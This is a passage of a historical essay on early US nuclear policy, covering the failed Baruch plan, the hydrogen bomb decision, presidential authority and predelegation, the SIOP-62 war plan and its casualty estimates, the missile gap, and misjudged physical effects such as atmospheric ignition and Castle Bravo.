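In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet abstention was enough to defeat the plan, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council and no system of control could work without Soviet participation. Talks continued until 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

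### Why it failed

One explanation is that Stalin would never have agreed. He had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Gromyko said he was "certain" that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He was speaking forty years later, but his account fits what Stalin did. Stalin also had practical reasons for distrust, because inspectors could have shown American bombers where to find the Soviet plants at a time when Curtis LeMay and other American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

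Soviet spying damaged American support for international control. News of a spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946 and made Americans more anxious to guard the "atomic secret", though historians disagree about how much it changed government policy. Spying cannot fully explain why the attempt failed, since a month later the US government published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed international control.

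Other historians put more weight on the American wish to keep the nuclear monopoly until the final stage of the plan. Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to a compromise, because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. That expectation explains why they bargained so little, but it does not show that a better offer would have succeeded. Any American government would have wanted to keep some bombs until it knew that inspection worked, and Stalin objected to inspection itself.

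Secrecy made the American side worse at judging its own position. Groves usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He based this partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, so most people who heard the estimate could not check his reasoning. Bush and Conant expected a much shorter monopoly, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing the case widely. In early 1946 Truman believed Groves, which gave him little reason to give up the monopoly for a treaty. Military planners were just as poorly informed. A January 1946 war plan called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves, when the United States had fewer than ten. Even so, Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed policy would have produced an agreement, and the evidence about Stalin supports them.

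They conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Besides the two governments' lack of commitment, they point to a problem that better diplomacy could not have solved. Inspection strict enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets, and looser inspection would have left the Americans unsure whether the Soviets were complying. They think an agreement would have needed very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough balance of power between the two countries.

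This is convincing for the plans under discussion in 1946, but less so as a claim that no agreement of any kind was possible, because the two governments argued almost entirely about complete schemes. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they have only one case and that historical work on the Soviet side is thin. They advise readers to learn more from how people made decisions than from the outcome.

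Zaidi and Dafoe are most surprised by how far the idea got. A government with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world officially proposed giving it up. They attribute this to fear of the bomb, the recent experience of a terrible war and an energetic campaign by the scientists. But much of the support was shallow. Some officials mainly wanted the Soviet Union to take the blame for refusing, and Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946. Stimson made his strongest appeal for an agreement with Moscow in September 1945, just before he retired. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that officials about to leave office may be unusually willing to back ambitious proposals, though two or three examples are weak evidence.

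### The Soviet bomb arrives early

After the talks failed, American policy depended on a nuclear monopoly that most officials expected to last well into the 1950s, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

| Forecast | Date made | Expected end of the monopoly | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Within four years | About 1 year too early |
| Groves | From November 1945 | About twenty years | About 16 years too late |
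| "Pincher" war plan | 1946 | 1956 | About 7 years too late |
| CIA | July 1949 | Mid-1951 at the earliest | At least 2 years too late |

Bush and Conant, writing before anyone had tested a bomb, predicted the timing of the first Soviet bomb more accurately than the CIA did a month before the Soviet test. Some policymakers were so confident in the American monopoly that they had opposed building a system to detect foreign tests. The Air Force had one working just in time, and on 3 September one of its aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test over the North Pacific. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that overconfidence may also have helped by weakening the case for a preventive attack, since few officials thought time was running out.

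### The hydrogen bomb decision

After the Soviet atomic test, the United States had neither a monopoly on the bomb nor a treaty to control it, and supporters of a hydrogen bomb argued for building one as fast as possible. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to do so. Eight of the committee's nine members met at the end of October 1949, and all of them advised against a crash programme.

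They disagreed about how absolute the refusal should be. Six, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the weapon "might become a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never produce it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" but tied their refusal to a proposal that the United States invite other countries to pledge not to develop hydrogen bombs. Fermi and Rabi thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test from a distance.

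The negotiators of 1946 had not tried this sort of limited agreement. It avoided the dispute over inspection and would have let the United States keep its atomic bombs. Washington never proposed it to Moscow. Stalin might well have refused or cheated. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. But an offer would have committed the United States to very little, and its hydrogen bomb design at the time turned out not to work. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable one in 1951.

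The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman then asked Acheson (now secretary of state), Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Lilienthal (the commission's chairman) for advice. They saw him on 31 January 1950 for about seven minutes. Lilienthal began to explain his doubts, but Truman cut him short. According to Acheson's aide Gordon Arneson, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice.

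About fifteen people gave the formal advice, apart from the Joint Chiefs, who wanted the hydrogen bomb, and a few members of Congress who lobbied for it. The public had learned of the debate only because a senator let it slip on television in November. In his announcement, Truman merely told the commission to continue work on all kinds of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Warner Schilling based his argument about minimal presidential decisions on this case. Within six weeks, though, Truman had approved preparations for production. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion nine months later, and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

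## Who could order a nuclear attack, and what the war plan would have done, 1945–1962

Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, but he kept almost all of the country's existing bombs out of military hands. When he left office three years later, the armed forces held nine complete weapons. By January 1961 they held about 90 percent of a stockpile of more than 18,000. By then several commanders had secret permission to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president. The Pentagon also had a single plan for using more than 3,000 nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, China and their allies.

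### A commission with hardly any bombs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did not settle who could order a nuclear attack. It gave the new Atomic Energy Commission custody of the weapons and let the president direct the commission to hand them over to the armed forces. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, an essay on the website The President and the Bomb, explains that this gave the president control in practice, because the military could not drop bombs it did not have. But nobody had written down that the decision was his. Early in 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, who was planning the force that became Strategic Air Command (SAC), wrote that the targets and times of attack would be chosen at a very high level, "probably" by the president.

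On paper, Britain had a say too. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, neither Britain nor the United States could use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. The two governments dropped the agreement in January 1948.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) spent the first three months of 1947 finding out what the Army had left it. On 3 April its chairman, David Lilienthal, brought Truman a short report. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, describes how Truman read that the supply of bombs was "very small" and came to a blank where the number should have been. Lilienthal told him the number, which was probably seven. None of the bombs was assembled. The civilian teams who knew how to assemble them had broken up after the war, and the Army had not finished training replacements.

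Production was also in trouble. The Army had shut down one of the three plutonium reactors in early 1946 and was running the other two at reduced power, because their graphite was swelling and bending the tubes that held the uranium. Some bomb parts were scarce. Truman was visibly shocked. Two weeks later he approved a second paper with blanks in it, then asked Lilienthal to keep the completed copy because it was too sensitive even for the White House files.

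The United States had a good reason to hide the number, since the Soviet Union might have taken more risks had it known how few bombs there were. But the secrecy also kept the facts from people who were supposed to make policy. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the 1946 act, complained in a 1949 speech that only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes the speech.

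### The custody dispute of 1948

In the spring of 1948, after a Communist takeover in Czechoslovakia, the military pressed for custody of the whole stockpile. In May, almost three years after Hiroshima, Secretary of the Army Kenneth Royall also asked who could authorize an atomic attack. He thought the Joint Chiefs might be able to order one on their own initiative, or that the decision might belong to the president or some other official. The State Department answered that the question had never officially come before it.

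The dispute came to a head at the White House on 21 July, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Wellerstein (2025) bases his account largely on Lilienthal's diary. Defense Secretary James Forrestal argued that divided control could cause fatal confusion in a surprise attack and that soldiers needed to handle a weapon before they used it. He added that the military could spread the bombs among several bases and would learn things that helped improve the designs. Lilienthal replied that the AEC had the expertise, and that the choice between civilian and military control was a matter of principle for the president to decide.

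Forrestal's arguments were sensible, but his colleagues weakened his case. Stuart Symington, the secretary of the Air Force, compared the bomb to goods that salesmen take out on the road. Truman answered, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon", and said it killed women, children and unarmed people. Royall complained that it made no sense to spend 98 percent of the atomic energy budget on weapons if nobody was going to use them. Two days later Truman told his cabinet that the AEC would keep the bombs.

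A paper called NSC-30 answered Royall's question in September. The National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy, concluded that the president would decide on the use of atomic weapons "when he considers such decision to be required". It recommended against deciding beforehand whether to use them or in what circumstances. It argued that nobody could predict the next war well enough, and that the Soviets might be tempted to attack if they heard Washington was even debating the matter. Even without a decision, the military would plan to use every weapon.

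NSC-30 settled who would give the order but gave the planners almost no guidance on what to prepare, so for the next decade the armed services mostly decided that for themselves. Wellerstein suggests that Truman had left the question open for so long because he did not want to think about using the bomb again. Lauder, reviewing the book, notes that Wellerstein believes Truman took control to prevent the bomb's use. But the arrangement depended on who was president, and Truman's successors inherited the same sole authority whether or not they shared his feelings about the bomb.

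### Korea: a careless answer and nine bombs

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and that summer Truman let the Air Force move bombs without their nuclear cores to Britain and the Pacific. On 1 August, according to PBS, the government decided to send ten B-29 bombers to Guam as an atomic task force. One crashed on take-off in California, and the rest reached Guam and stood by.

Chinese troops had entered the Korean War in October 1950, and in late November they began a large offensive. At a press conference on November 30, Truman said the United States would take whatever steps were necessary. A reporter asked whether that included the atomic bomb. According to the transcript published by the Truman Library (1950), Truman replied that it included "every weapon that we have" and that there had always been active consideration of its use. Asked about targets, he said the military would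 have to decide, and added that the commander in the field would have charge of the weapons, "as he always has".

This was wrong on a point that NSC-30 had settled. The White House issued a correction the same day, stating that "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atom bomb", but no law covered the matter. The first version had already spread abroad, and on 2 December the Wanganui Chronicle (1950), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the choice of weapons was up to the field commander. Britain had held a veto over the bomb's use seven years earlier, but when its prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington, he obtained only a statement that Truman hoped never to use the bomb and wished to keep him informed.

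No commander in Korea had a usable bomb, so the slip did not bring an attack closer. But it would have misled a foreign government listening to the president that morning about who controlled American nuclear weapons.

In April 1951, days before dismissing General Douglas MacArthur as commander in Korea, Truman transferred nine complete bombs to the Air Force, which moved them to Guam. They were the only complete weapons he handed over. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020) puts the stockpile in his last year at 720, so the military held about one in eighty. But in September 1952 Truman approved a paper under which the Defense Department would hold the weapons kept overseas and as many at home as it needed for readiness. The paper also set out a chain of command, from the president to the secretary of defense, and distinguished holding a weapon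 from having permission to use it.

The fighting in Korea ended in July 1953 without a nuclear attack. Three years later Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said in *Life* magazine that he had warned China of a nuclear attack if the peace talks did not progress. He said it was "a pretty fair inference" that the threat had worked. In *Atomic Diplomacy During the Korean War*, Dingman treats this as only a purported explanation. Stalin had died in March 1953, and his successors had their own reasons to end the war. Still, Dulles's account gave people in Washington who believed it a reason to think nuclear threats were useful and fairly safe.

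### Eisenhower's advance permission

Eisenhower viewed nuclear weapons differently from Truman. In 1956 he approved *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy* (reproduced in *The President and the Bomb*), which set a policy to "integrate nuclear weapons with other weapons" and to use them in general war, and in smaller wars if the president authorized it. The president could give that authorization in advance.

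Over his two terms, Eisenhower transferred the stockpile to the military. Civilians could not hold the cores of sealed-pit weapons separately, and once Soviet aircraft carried hydrogen bombs, it was dangerous to wait for the AEC to deliver cores to air bases. After the transfer, the president's control depended on soldiers obeying orders and, from the 1960s, on coded locks.

Predelegation addressed the risk that one bomb on Washington could kill the president and everyone entitled to take over. If nobody else could order retaliation, an enemy could prevent it by hitting a single city. Eisenhower began in the mid-1950s by delegating authority for air defence, where pilots might have only minutes to stop a bomber, and in May 1957 he signed a broader authorization. An earlier draft, described in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Draft) from The President and the Bomb, limited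 commanders to military targets and to weapons no larger or more numerous than necessary, and required them to report to the president immediately.

Officials then spent about two years writing instructions for the commanders, including the heads of SAC and of the European and Atlantic commands. Burr (2001) published the instructions in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, after an eight-year effort to get them released. A commander could use nuclear weapons without a presidential order after a nuclear attack on the United States or a major assault on large American forces abroad, if he had no time or no way to reach higher authority. The permission lapsed as soon as he could contact the president or a successor.

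Eisenhower edited the drafts of the instructions himself. In June 1958 he objected that letting a local commander decide "would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a fast-moving attack might require more delegation. He wanted language that nobody could stretch "through accident or misinformation". In November 1959 he told the deputy secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood it the same way. Only six or seven of them would read the instructions, and each would certify that he had shown them to nobody. Dulles worried that allies would find out and try to restrict American weapons on their soil or expel American forces.

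The instructions included safeguards. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* covered retaliation when a nuclear attack had "in fact occurred", officers had confirmed it by procedures the president had approved, and the commander could not reach the Joint Chiefs, so losing contact alone was not enough. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required that commander to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

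The rules for responding to attacks on American forces overseas were looser. As Burr points out, they did not clearly separate nuclear from conventional attacks, so if Soviet tanks overran American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war himself. Eisenhower had doubts about this but accepted it, partly because he trusted his commanders and did not think Soviet leaders would launch such a suicidal attack.

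Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, thought this trust was misplaced. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* he recalls finding, around 1960, that the Pacific commander had passed his authority to subordinates because radio links across the ocean often failed. If bad weather had cut those links during a crisis, an officer on a remote base could have thought that a war had begun. The released papers confirm that Eisenhower delegated authority in advance, which was a secret when Ellsberg learned of it. The evidence that the Pacific commander delegated it further is mainly Ellsberg's own account.

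Secrecy weakened the case for predelegation, which could deter the Soviet Union only as far as Soviet leaders guessed that killing the president would not stop retaliation. But the National Security Archive notes that presidents gave these instructions partly to reduce the danger of a catastrophic exchange. A president who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson seem to have kept the instructions in force.

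### The Taiwan Strait, 1958

While officials were drafting the instructions, a crisis showed how far military planning had gone beyond what political leaders had decided. In August 1958 Chinese Communist artillery began shelling Quemoy, an island just off the mainland that was held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. The United States had promised to defend Taiwan but had not said clearly whether it would defend the small offshore islands. American commanders' plans assumed early nuclear strikes on airfields near the Chinese coast, and Air Force units in the Pacific had prepared little for a conventional fight.

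Eisenhower would not agree. The New York Sun's *Eisenhower Opposed Using Nuclear Weapons*, drawing on declassified Air Force documents, reports that he overruled some of his commanders and ordered them not to use nuclear weapons if China blockaded the strait. The commanders had to improvise conventional plans during the crisis. The State Department's *National Security Policy*, a list of declassified papers, includes the record of a meeting from this period at which Eisenhower discussed both the rules for using nuclear weapons and the Taiwan Strait with his adviser Gordon Gray.

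Presidential control worked here, and nothing suggests that any commander meant to disobey. But the planners had narrowed Eisenhower's choices without asking him. If the fighting had spread in the first days, his only practical options might have been a nuclear attack, a poorly prepared conventional attack or a retreat. The commanders had some excuse, since his own written policy required them to treat nuclear weapons as part of the normal arsenal.

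### How planners built SIOP-62

By the late 1950s the Air Force, the Navy and the regional commands were each planning their own nuclear attacks. They often chose the same targets, and one service's bomb could have destroyed another's aircraft. SAC's target study for 1959 listed 1,100 airfields and 1,200 population centres, according to Motherboard's *The US Declassifies Its 1959 List of Cold War Nuke Targets*. In November 1958 Eisenhower heard a briefing on an imagined war in which the United States hit every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people with a nuclear weapon. He objected that there was a limit to the devastation human beings could endure, and asked which targets would paralyse the Soviet Union most efficiently.

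The next study recommended an "optimum mix" of military and urban-industrial targets. In August 1960 Eisenhower approved a single plan to attack them. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, had objected because he feared that SAC would control everything. He was largely right, since General Power, SAC's commander, also became director of the new Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, at SAC's headquarters in Nebraska. SAC had argued that only it had the computers for the job, but Navy investigators later found that it used them for less than 5 percent of the targeting work.

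The result was SIOP-62, the war plan for fiscal year 1962, which took effect in April 1961. The National Security Archive has reconstructed the staff's method from censored documents. The Joint Chiefs set the required levels of damage, which appear to have been a 90 percent chance of severe damage to Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces and a 90 percent chance of destroying half the industrial floor space in the cities on the list. Analysts grouped nearby installations into "target islands" and chose an aim point for each. They assigned enough weapons to each aim point to reach the required damage, then worked out a timetable so that no bomber would fly into another's explosion.

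Much of the plan's size came from how planners calculated the number of weapons each target needed. If each weapon independently has a chance *p* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* weapons arrives is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Planners estimated *p* at 74.5 percent for the alert force, the bombers and missiles kept ready to leave at short notice. One weapon therefore nearly met the Joint Chiefs' minimum of 75 percent, while two gave 93.5 percent and three gave 98.3 percent. The planners wanted 97 percent for 202 of the most important aim points, so each of those needed three weapons. On average, more than two of the three would arrive and explode.

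In February 1961, Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, told the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, that raising the required chance of severe damage from 90 to 99 percent would double the force needed, and lowering it to 70 percent would halve it. The formula gives nearly the same result, because cutting the chance of failure from one in ten to one in a hundred takes twice as many weapons. Raising the requirement by a few percentage points could therefore justify hundreds of extra bombs.

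Planners also counted only blast damage and ignored fire and radiation. When McNamara asked how many weapons they would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki, the answer was three weapons of 80 kilotons each. Together, they would have had about eleven times the explosive power of the Nagasaki bomb.

### What the plan would have done

*New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) lists 1,043 aim points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. Earlier releases had put the total at 1,060. The plan's 16 options differed in how many hours of warning SAC would have, and so in how many bombers it could launch, but none let the president choose a different kind of war.

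The best official estimate of deaths is in a Joint Chiefs report of June 1961, which the Archive's blog, Unredacted, described in *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). The journalist Fred Kaplan gives higher figures, based on notes he took from Navy files in 1981, shortly before the Navy closed them again.

| | Alert force only | Full force |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1,706 | more than 3,200 |
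| Aim points | 725 | 1,043 to 1,060 |
| Soviet cities attacked | 199 | 295 |
| Explosive power (Kaplan) | 2,164 megatons | 7,847 megatons |
| Soviet deaths (Joint Chiefs) | about 80 million | about 108 million |
| Chinese deaths (Joint Chiefs) | no figure | about 104 million |
| Soviet and Chinese deaths (Kaplan) | 175 million | 285 million |

Some details of the official figures are unresolved. The report gives Soviet deaths from the full force as 54 percent of 217 million people, which would be 117 million rather than 108 million. It also estimates 2.6 million deaths in Poland, where the targets were air defences.

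Ellsberg's total is much larger. He recalls that in 1961 he asked how many people the plan would kill and received a graph from the Joint Chiefs that rose from 275 million immediate deaths to 325 million after six months, for the Soviet Union and China alone. Further answers added deaths in Eastern Europe and from fallout over allied and neutral countries, bringing the total to around 600 million. Researchers have not found the graph. Ellsberg copied many planning papers but lost them when a storm flooded their hiding place. His figure for immediate deaths is close to Kaplan's, and the rest of his total comes largely from slower deaths and from countries outside the Soviet Union and China. Declassified histories confirm that fallout would have exceeded the Joint Chiefs' own limits, so a large toll in those other countries is believable, but the total of 600 million depends on Ellsberg's memory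 alone.

Even by the lowest figures, the plan would have been the largest killing in history, and it would not have made the United States safe. Dean Acheson, then an outside adviser on Berlin, asked how much of the Soviet strategic force it would destroy. The Joint Chiefs estimated that only 42 percent of the force would suffer severe damage, even if the United States struck first.

### Kistiakowsky, Shoup and the planners' defence

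George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, got into SAC headquarters in November 1960 only because he carried a letter from the president. He reported that the war plan's damage rules produced "overkill" and unjustified demands for more forces. The plan listed the same targets whether the United States struck first or second, so in retaliation SAC would send as many as five weapons against an airfield whose bombers had probably left. Eisenhower confided to an aide that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", but he had two months left in office and did not change it.

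Many senior officers agreed with Kistiakowsky. Burke pointed out that planners counted a bomb that missed its aim point as doing no damage, although misses would "kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander, wrote that with some 3,400 weapons exploding, "our weapons can be a hazard to ourselves as well as our enemy". The Army called the attacks on cities indiscriminate and wasteful. Rivalry contributed to these objections, since a smaller plan would have reduced SAC's budget and its power over the other services. But Kistiakowsky, who had no service to defend, made the same technical points as Felt and Burke.

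General David Shoup, commandant of the Marine Corps, raised the moral objection. By Kaplan's account, which draws on interviews, Shoup saw a chart of expected Chinese deaths at a briefing and asked whether the United States could leave China out if China was not fighting. Power replied that he hoped nobody would think of it, because "it would really screw up the plan". Shoup then said that a plan that killed millions of Chinese when it was not their war was not a good plan, and "not the American way". The dialogue may be polished, but Shoup also complained in writing. In February 1961 he told the Joint Chiefs that the plan dictated an attack on "a single list of Sino-Soviet countries", whereas a policy Eisenhower had approved in 1959 treated the Soviet Union as the main enemy and called for attacks on China only "as necessary". Shoup acknowledged a procedure for withholding strikes but thought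 it too weak to rely on.

The planners had serious reasons for designing the plan as they did. Twining had argued in 1959 that nuclear operations should be ready for automatic execution and rely as little as possible on communications after the war began. Soviet weapons would probably destroy radio stations and headquarters within minutes, and a president with many options might have no way to send his choice. Bombers also depended on earlier strikes to open corridors through Soviet air defences, so removing targets could get later crews killed. Phil Walton, a former SAC war-plans officer, wrote in a comment on the Unredacted post that fewer than half of the early bombers and missiles were ready at any time, so it was normal to aim several at one target. Kistiakowsky himself called the plan the best that could be expected under the circumstances and recommended putting it into effect.

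This defence justifies a single coordinated plan with few choices in it, but it does less to explain the attack on China. If planners had prepared a version without Chinese targets in advance, choosing it would have taken only one extra word in the launch order. Ellsberg recalls planners in the Pacific telling him that they were working around the clock to finish one plan and could not produce another. This is plausible, since they did most of the calculations by hand. But the obstacle was a shortage of staff, and nobody had decided that tens of millions of lives were worth less than the cost of fixing it. The need for speed also does not explain why planners ignored fire and radiation.

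During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the White House aide Carl Kaysen proposed an alternative to the war plan. A summary of his work, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), describes a small surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. It would have killed far fewer people than the war plan, but it would have been easier for a president to talk himself into, and it depended on hitting every important target.

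McNamara pushed for more choice, and the next plan, SIOP-63, took effect in August 1962. It offered five main options, some of which avoided cities, and the planners counted as many as 4,000 possible courses of action. But they wrote in their official history that nobody could know whether the Soviets would spare American cities in return, and that the communications needed for a selective war would probably not survive its opening. One insider later described the options as "five choices for massive retaliation". Presidents did not get truly limited options until the late 1970s.

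### The missile gap

The demand for speed came partly from a mistaken belief about Soviet missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, and in October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. In November a government panel, the Gaither committee, warned Eisenhower that American bombers could soon be vulnerable to a surprise missile attack. According to Ellsberg, who read the secret forecasts at RAND, the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade. Symington, by then a senator, wrote to Eisenhower about the danger in 1958, and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

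If the forecasts had been right, a few hundred missiles arriving with fifteen minutes' warning could have destroyed most of SAC on the ground. Before the United States had working reconnaissance satellites, it could not check the forecasts because it did not know where the Soviet missile bases were. Nikita Khrushchev made things worse by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

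In September 1961, drawing on satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers able to reach the United States. Ellsberg remembers the finding as four missiles, all at one site, against about forty American ones. Either number was far too small for a disarming attack. In October the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the United States was well ahead.

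American officials had also overestimated Soviet bombers a few years earlier. In the mid-1950s they predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers, but in 1956 it had only about thirty of the jet type that had caused the alarm. The CIA had made the opposite mistake in 1949, when it forecast that the Soviet atomic bomb would come later than it did. In all three cases officials had little direct evidence. The Air Force also had an incentive to overestimate bombers and missiles, because its budget grew with the size of the threat.

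By the time of the correction, the United States had already acted on the error. SAC was moving half its bombers to ground alert, with crews ready to take off within minutes, and Kennedy had sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes in his first months in office. McNamara did not reverse the buildup when the new estimate came in, and the land-based force eventually levelled off at about 1,000 missiles. The supposed missile gap did not cause all of this. The Air Force had begun its main missile programme in 1954, three years before Sputnik, and putting missiles on submarines is a sensible answer to the threat of surprise attack whichever side is ahead. The false forecasts mainly sped things up, and they made it harder to argue for slowing down to work out how to control the weapons.

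Ellsberg concluded that the Soviet Union had never been preparing a first strike, because it could have built many more missiles between 1958 and 1961 and had chosen not to. The evidence doesn't fully support this. The first Soviet missile was huge, expensive and slow to fuel, and Khrushchev may have been waiting for a better one. But Soviet leaders now knew that Washington had counted their missiles and that their four-year bluff no longer hid their weakness.

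## Physical effects that experts miscalculated or missed

American forecasts of Soviet missiles were wrong partly because officials had little evidence about the secret programme. The physicists who designed American bombs knew their own weapons far better, but they still made large mistakes about what the explosions would do.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley to study how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that the explosion would create temperatures higher than any before on earth. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to cause more reactions, they could spread around the world. Teller had a similar worry about hydrogen in the oceans.

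Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. According to Ord, Compton later recalled thinking that Nazi slavery would be better than a chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Meanwhile Hans Bethe, another member of the group, did a first calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he describes in an interview reprinted in *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*. Teller later had Emil Konopinski work through the problem in detail at Los Alamos.

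The burning can spread only if fusion adds energy to the hot air faster than radiation carries it away, so the calculation compares these two rates. Fusion adds energy slowly because nitrogen nuclei carry a strong positive charge and repel each other. Meanwhile, free electrons in the hot air give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating the air next to the fireball.

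Konopinski, Teller and a third physicist, C. Marvin, set out the full argument in the Los Alamos report LA-602. They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react as readily as their size allowed, but losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. The remains of a fission bomb reach only several tens of millions of degrees, according to the reference text *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions*. By LA-602's figures, heating a ball of air a little over 100 metres across to the dangerous temperature would require completely fissioning about 1,500 tonnes of material. The Hiroshima bomb fissioned about one kilogram.

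LA-602 was written in 1946, after the first test, but Bethe insisted that the physicists had settled the question before it. Its summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that no self-sustaining reaction "is likely to be started". The three physicists also wrote that the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support, and that more work was highly desirable.

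*Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* treats the episode as a model of care. Physicists in a wartime race stopped to ask whether their work could destroy the world, and some of the best did the calculations and went over them together. Bethe was so certain it would not happen that he did not think about the danger at the first test, where Fermi jokingly offered bets on it.

Ord agrees that the physicists took the danger seriously but criticizes how they checked it. Secrecy prevented outside review, and the people doing the calculation wanted the bomb to go ahead. Compton, who had been so alarmed, never saw Bethe's or Konopinski's calculation, according to Bethe. Ord also doubts that a handful of scientists in one country had the right to decide for everyone that the check was good enough.

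The physics supports the first view, since the margin was enormous at any temperature a real bomb could reach. But Ord's criticism does not depend on the answer being wrong. He suggests that a second team could have analysed the problem separately and a "red team" could have looked for the best arguments against proceeding. The project had enough cleared physicists to do both without breaking secrecy. It had no control over work in Germany, where a similar question came up. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg never gave him a final answer on whether a chain reaction would stay under control.

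### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Ord gives the predicted yield as 5 megatons, other accounts give 6, and *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb and larger than that of any later American test.

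The bomb's fuel combined deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, with two isotopes of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, another form of hydrogen, which fuses easily with deuterium. The designers counted on this reaction but assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, would contribute nothing. But the explosion's fastest neutrons also broke up lithium-7, which made more tritium and left a neutron free to cause further reactions. Ord reports that lithium-7 contributed more energy than lithium-6, and that designers later made lithium-7 the main ingredient of American hydrogen bombs.

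The fireball sucked up pulverized coral, which drifted east and fell as radioactive ash. A few hours after the explosion, it reached Rongelap, an atoll about 150 kilometres away. Nobody had warned the islanders, and some children played in the ash. American forces removed the islanders about two days later. By then many were vomiting, and skin burns and hair loss followed. Many of those exposed as children later developed thyroid disease. In all, more than 200 Marshall Islanders were on contaminated atolls.

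The ash also fell on the 23 crew members of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone the United States had announced. All of them developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Japanese doctors blamed radiation, while American officials blamed hepatitis from his blood transfusions. Lewis Strauss, the AEC chairman, told reporters that the boat must have been well inside the danger zone.

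The error in the predicted yield explains only part of this harm. The night before the test, forecasters reported that the winds were becoming less favourable, but the commanders went ahead. They had moved Rongelap's people away before the much smaller tests of 1946 but did not in 1954. The general danger was not new either. At Los Alamos, Reines had estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to contaminate the air in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (1947).

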